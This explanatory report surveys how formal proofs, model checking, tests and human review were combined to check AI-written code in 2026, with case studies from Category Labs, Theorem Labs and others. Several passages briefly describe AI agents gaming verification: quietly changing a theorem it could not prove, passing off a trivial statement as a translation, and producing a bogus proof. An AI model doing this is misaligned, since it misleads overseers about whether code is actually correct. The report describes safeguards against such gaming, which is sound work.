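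The theorem is about a model of Cedar in Lean, roughly a tenth the size of the Rust program that customers use. To check that the two give the same answers, Amazon runs about 100 million random tests on both every night. Each test takes 5 microseconds on the model and 7 on the Rust program, for a total of about 20 minutes of processor time. These tests catch many of the differences that Tolmach and Klaus worry about, but not a difference that affects only one request in many billions.

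A short statement can depend on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement takes a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because if one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the true group would be missing and the theorem would be false. A successful proof gives this kind of evidence only when the statement is demanding. A proof that `Max` returns at least zero could succeed even if `Max` didn't return the maximum.

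Specifications can also be run as tests. This needs four kinds of test, which Agarwal and colleagues illustrate with a search that returns a number's first position in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is not there.

| Test | Right verdict | Mistake that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Input: find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept | the precondition forbids repeated numbers |
| Input: find 2 in 3, 2, 3 | reject | the precondition does not require a sorted list |
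| Output: −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | accept | the postcondition forgets that a number may be missing |
| Output: 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | reject | the postcondition allows any matching position |

A test of the last kind would have exposed `MaxCorrect`, which accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. The tests must be good, since programming competitors' "hacks" exposed faulty specifications that the contests' official tests had missed. Relying on tests brings back the problem of untested inputs, which a proof is supposed to solve. But a specification often has far fewer special cases than the program, so a modest set of tests covers more of it.

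Testers can look for a ridiculous program that the specification allows, as Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended in 1976. One example is a maximum function that always returns 0. An agent could spend a few minutes searching for such a program before another agent spends hours on the proof.

The third remedy is to have different authors for the specification and the code. For Lean, the tool comparator enforces this separation, so an agent that fails to prove the statement cannot quietly change it. The Lean Language Reference explains that comparator also builds the untrusted proof in isolation, in case the file contains malicious code.

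Having separate agents write the specifications and the code may not prevent shared mistakes. VCG does this, and more than a tenth of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have misread some requests in the same way. Vempaty and colleagues did not try using a second model or having a person write the specifications. The person who runs the shop is best placed to specify how the discount works at exactly $100.

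### How much of the 1979 objection returns

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that nobody would read program proofs and that people would therefore have no reason to believe them. They were right that the proofs would go unread, since nobody is going to read all the Rocq that Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. But their conclusion was mostly wrong, because a few programs can check every line, and many people have studied those programs. The bugs of July 2026 weaken this argument a little, but programmers fixed them quickly and then added kernels that make it much harder to get an invalid proof accepted.

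Those bugs also show that the social process described in 1979 still matters. Kumar's false proof lasted only three days because a disproof of one of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics was certain to attract experts. A false proof that an invoicing program adds up correctly would surprise nobody, so it might go unnoticed for years.

The critics' argument about specifications is now stronger. In 1979 they worried that specifications would be long and full of mistakes, but they assumed that a programmer would write them. Now an agent may write the specification, and perhaps no person has thought about it at all. Better tools can reduce such mistakes, but they can't remove the need for a person's judgement. Fedorin (2026) points out in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside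 the program, so it is no longer a purely technical matter.

How much this matters depends on how many people use the specification. Thousands of programmers have used, argued over and corrected the published standards for compression and encryption. De Millo and colleagues thought this kind of scrutiny made a theorem believable, and an agent that proves that its code meets such a standard can benefit from it. The rules for one company's sick pay may have been read carefully by only one person, or by no one, and proving that code follows them does not mean anyone else has reviewed them.

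## How programmers combine proof, testing and review in 2026

Programmers can benefit from formal methods without finishing a proof, because stating exactly what a program should do often exposes a bug. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recommends that teams start with bug-finding and add proofs later, and several teams have worked this way. Most of the evidence comes from the teams' own accounts, and few of them ran comparisons.

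### Finding bugs with a formal model

Boris Cherny's 16 bug fixes came from a September 2026 run on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications on Claude. Claude modelled parts of the SDK in Lean and in TLA+, a language for describing the steps a system can take. Some of the fixes were for race conditions, which are errors that appear only when events happen in certain orders.

*The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) explains how TLA+ finds such errors, using the example of three computers that have to elect a leader. The model lists what each computer may do, such as start an election or cast a vote, and requires that there never be two leaders. A program called a model checker then examines all 38 states the system can reach and finds none with two leaders. If someone changes one rule so that a computer can vote twice, the checker returns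 a six-step sequence that ends with two leaders.

A model with nine computers has more than a million states. The checker's result holds only for the number of computers in the model, so a guarantee for any number requires a proof. A model can also misrepresent the code, so a bug found in the model may not exist in the code. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on that implements Cherny's method, has the coding agent trace each counterexample to lines of source code and help reproduce the bug there.

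The 16 fixes are Cherny's own count. Tolmach, Klaus and Lorica mention no comparison in which the same AI model reviewed the code without the formal models, so nobody can tell how many of the fixes depended on the formal models.

*Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* reports a similar result for pKVM, the Android software that keeps virtual machines apart. An agent wrote specifications in ordinary C that programmers can run, and the project found four substantial bugs that nobody had known about, including some that could corrupt memory.

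### What Category Labs' trials compared

Category Labs develops software for Monad, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement). In May 2026 the company said that AI models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). A later Category Labs report describes individual trials with more mixed results.

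Monad accepts transactions before it has finished calculating the balances from the last few blocks, so a sender may already have spent the money for the fee. To prevent this, the design reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account. An early version checked the reserve only in the sender's account. But a transaction from Bob could sometimes run code that emptied Alice's account. Alice then couldn't pay the fee for a transaction Monad had already accepted, and the whole chain would stop. Category Labs found this error in 2025 during a hand proof of the design that took four person-weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it when reviewing the same document in June 2026, but found a different, perhaps subtler error.

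Another bug appeared in a design that let users change the size of their reserve. Category Labs gave several models the design document and recorded whether they found the bug.

| Model and date | Task | Found the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | review | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | attempt a proof | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | review | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | review, with an old proof of another design | yes |
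| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | review | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | review | yes |

Asking for a proof helped Opus 4.6 but was unnecessary for its successor. Category Labs warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions and that the newer models' training data may have included earlier discussions of the bug.

A third bug had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated reviews of the C++ code. When the researchers supplied a formal specification and asked for a sketch of a proof, the model produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when they asked for a counterexample to the specification. Finding this bug took a precise specification and a direct question, but no proof. Agents can also spend days trying to prove a false statement. Category Labs therefore writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design, asks again, and only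 then requests a proof.

But a proof of the actual code found something else that review had missed, a read past the end of one array into the array next to it. The rules of C++ let the compiler assume that a program never does this, even when the arrays are side by side in memory. Category Labs shows the danger with a small program that stores 123 in the second array and then overwrites it with 0 by writing past the end of the first. Memory now holds 0, but the compiled function returns 123. Opus 4.8 missed the original error even when asked to look for undefined behaviour.

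These trials cannot show which method finds more bugs overall, because Category Labs mostly tested models on bugs that its formal work had already found. A fair comparison would also include bugs that review finds and proof misses. Viggiano's *Monad Bugfinder* describes how the Monad Foundation's security team uses AI to look for bugs in the same software without proofs and checks the results against bugs that outsiders have reported.

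### Reducing the work of writing specifications

Cherny and Category Labs chose what to examine, whereas the GitHub workflow described in *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) leaves that choice to agents. The agents study a repository, write specifications and prove theorems about it in Lean, with almost no human labour. On three codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in the software that steers a drone. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, since agents that choose their own theorems can prove many unimportant ones.

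Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, asks people to specify a whole class of tasks at once. If a company wants to translate 500 programs into another language, for example, a person defines once what counts as a correct translation, and software uses that definition to generate a theorem for each program.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a trial of this method on 1,276 statements from a programming textbook, which agents translated from Rocq to Lean. The main difficulty was defining a correct translation. It is not enough to require that each statement can be proved from the other, because any two true statements pass that test, and an agent could translate "my compiler is correct" as "1 = 1". The company's definition also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. A mistake in such a definition would affect every task, but the definition is all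 that reviewers need to check.

The agents translated 1,237 statements and proved the translations correct without help. Another 39 remained because six of them were hard and blocked the other 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. The number of finished statements was measured, but the claimed 350-fold saving depends on that estimate and leaves out the work of building the generator.

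The method, like the proof of Claude's Python interpreter, needs an older program to define the right answer. The method also preserves that program's mistakes, so a faithful translation of Java's `abs` would still return a negative number for the smallest integer.

### Why Jane Street changed its mind

The trading firm Jane Street announced in June 2026 that it was building a formal methods team, after telling people for 25 years that it wasn't interested. It had thought formal methods cost too much outside special cases such as hardware design, even for its most critical software, and it cites seL4 as an example of that cost.

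One reason for the change is that AI models make proofs less work to write and let more programmers write them. Jane Street also sees greater benefits from proofs, because its people spend a lot of time checking agents' code, which they find overcomplicated, full of odd bugs and prone to breaking rules that the rest of the program relies on. Proofs could take over some of that checking and give agents better feedback while they work. The firm bases this expectation on its experience with types, which let a compiler reject certain errors everywhere in a program. For example, a type system that prevents two threads from changing the same data at once removes that error from all code that follows the type system's rules, whereas tests check only some of the ways the code can run.

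This plan has no results yet. In June the firm found that models still needed human guidance through complex proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 has since proved all the VeriContest programs without that guidance, but those programs are much smaller than a trading system.

### Letting agents rewrite code for speed

A proof can also save work after the code is finished. If a theorem covers everything that matters about a program's results, an agent can rewrite the program repeatedly, as long as it proves the theorem again each time. In The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, Leonardo de Moura suggests writing a slow, simple program as the specification and having an agent prove that a fast one gives the same answers.

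For example, suppose a simple program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and an agent replaces the loop with n × (n + 1) ÷ 2. In signed 32-bit arithmetic, the loop gives the right answer up to n = 65,535, but the product n × (n + 1) is already too large at n = 46,341. Tests with n up to 1,000 would pass, but a proof that the two programs agree would fail. The agent can fix the formula by halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying. The proof then succeeds for every n up to 65,535.

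Agents used this approach on lean-zip, the compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Lorica reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds. Other compression libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory. De Moura says that Microsoft's proofs for its SymCrypt encryption library likewise remain manageable as engineers rewrite the code for particular processors.

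The method did not always work in mid-2026. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean. Language models proved several demanding properties of it in about 20 minutes, but it was ten times slower than the standard one. The blogger also tried to replace parts of Lean programs with fast processor instructions and prove the two equivalent, but this worked only for tiny functions.

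By December, agents had written a 1,053-line program in processor instructions and proved it correct. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had them optimize a program that prints the sequence from a children's counting game, in which players say "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and "Buzz" for multiples of 5. Programmers compete to print this sequence as fast as possible. A Lean theorem states that the agents' program prints exactly the right characters on up to 64 threads. The program's slowest run produced 334 gigabytes a second, compared with a human record of 224, but part of the difference is due to the older processor used for the record.

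Proof makes a fresh review unnecessary only for the properties in the theorem. FizzBuzz is an ideal case because its specification is short and complete, but an agent could add a timing leak to an encryption program without violating a theorem about its output. Programmers still need benchmarks to measure speed and memory.

### What tests and people still have to do

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which a supervised agent wrote all 77,700 lines of the project's security software. A verifier proved 49,280 conditions, but the proofs missed several critical defects. The project also relied on tests against known answers and other programs, which can expose the same misreading of a standard in both the specification and the code.

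Someone also has to decide what users need. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) used TLA+, Lean and Java tests to check one rule about a shop's stock, but left people to set the requirements and review the changes. Category Labs proved that every accepted transaction in Monad's design could pay its fee. The theorem didn't cover an inconvenience in the design, which let one account cancel the work of another that had called it. Developers later added a way to avoid this.

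Proof can lead to a simpler design, but people who know the project still have to decide whether it is worth the risk of a late change. Category Labs' formal work led to a simpler version of the reserve system, with definitions and proofs less than half as long. The company hasn't adopted it, partly because the idea came after outside auditors had checked the old version.

Monad's test network crashed because its programmers had not shared knowledge. One programmer changed what it meant to read an account's balance while others were writing code that relied on the old meaning. A proof of the code would have caught the mismatch, but only after somebody wrote the code. A conversation during review might have prevented it and would also have taught the team how the new version worked.

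People also take responsibility for releasing a change. At Anthropic, AI reviewers check proposed changes but a person still approves them, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That approval is better informed if the person knows which properties the proof covers and has reviewed what it leaves out.

### Dividing the work for one product

An app that splits a restaurant bill among friends might have three parts, all written by agents: a parser that reads the receipt file, a payment rule that calculates and charges each share, and a screen that displays the result. The team might check them as follows.

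| Part | Prove | Test | Have a person read or look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | no file up to 1 MB can crash it or make it read outside its memory | totals from 500 real receipts | the theorem and the list of accepted formats |
| Payment rule | shares add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent | charges and refunds on the payment company's test system | the rule, its specification and the code |
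| Screen layout | nothing | every button, at several screen sizes | the screens, on a real phone |

The parser needs a proof because anyone can upload a malicious file. Its theorem is the same kind that Anthropic and Theorem proved for existing libraries. But a parser that read every total as zero would also satisfy that theorem, so the team needs to test the parser on real receipts with known totals, and should keep some of them hidden from the agent. Once the proof checks and the tests pass, nobody has to read the parser's code line by line. Kleppmann's prediction that people will stop looking at AI-written code is most plausible for parts like this.

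Suppose three friends split a $100.00 bill under the payment rule. Rounding each share to $33.33 collects only $99.99. A test with $90.00 would miss the error, but the proof would fail. A correct program charges one person $33.34 and the others $33.33 each. The specification doesn't determine who pays the extra cent, so the product's owner has to choose.

The app must also avoid charging anyone twice. If it sends a charge and loses the reply, it may send the charge again. A TLA+ model can check every order in which messages arrive, get lost or repeat, up to a chosen number of retries. A person should read the properties in that model, since an agent may get them wrong too. Imandra, which sells verification tools, reports in *Using Claude & CodeLogician to formally verify a Stripe Payment Flow* that its tool caught a real bug in Claude's payment code, but that Claude had also written logically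 flawed goals for the tool to check. The code for this part is short and handles money, so reading it as well takes little time and prepares someone to answer a customer's complaint.

A proof would add little to the screen layout, because no formula can express whether a tired diner can see who owes what, and users will quickly notice a misplaced button. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a whole website written in a language designed for proof. The developer proved only a few things about it and relied on tests that click through the pages in a real browser. For the bill-splitting app, the team can run similar tests after every change and then watch a few people try to pay.
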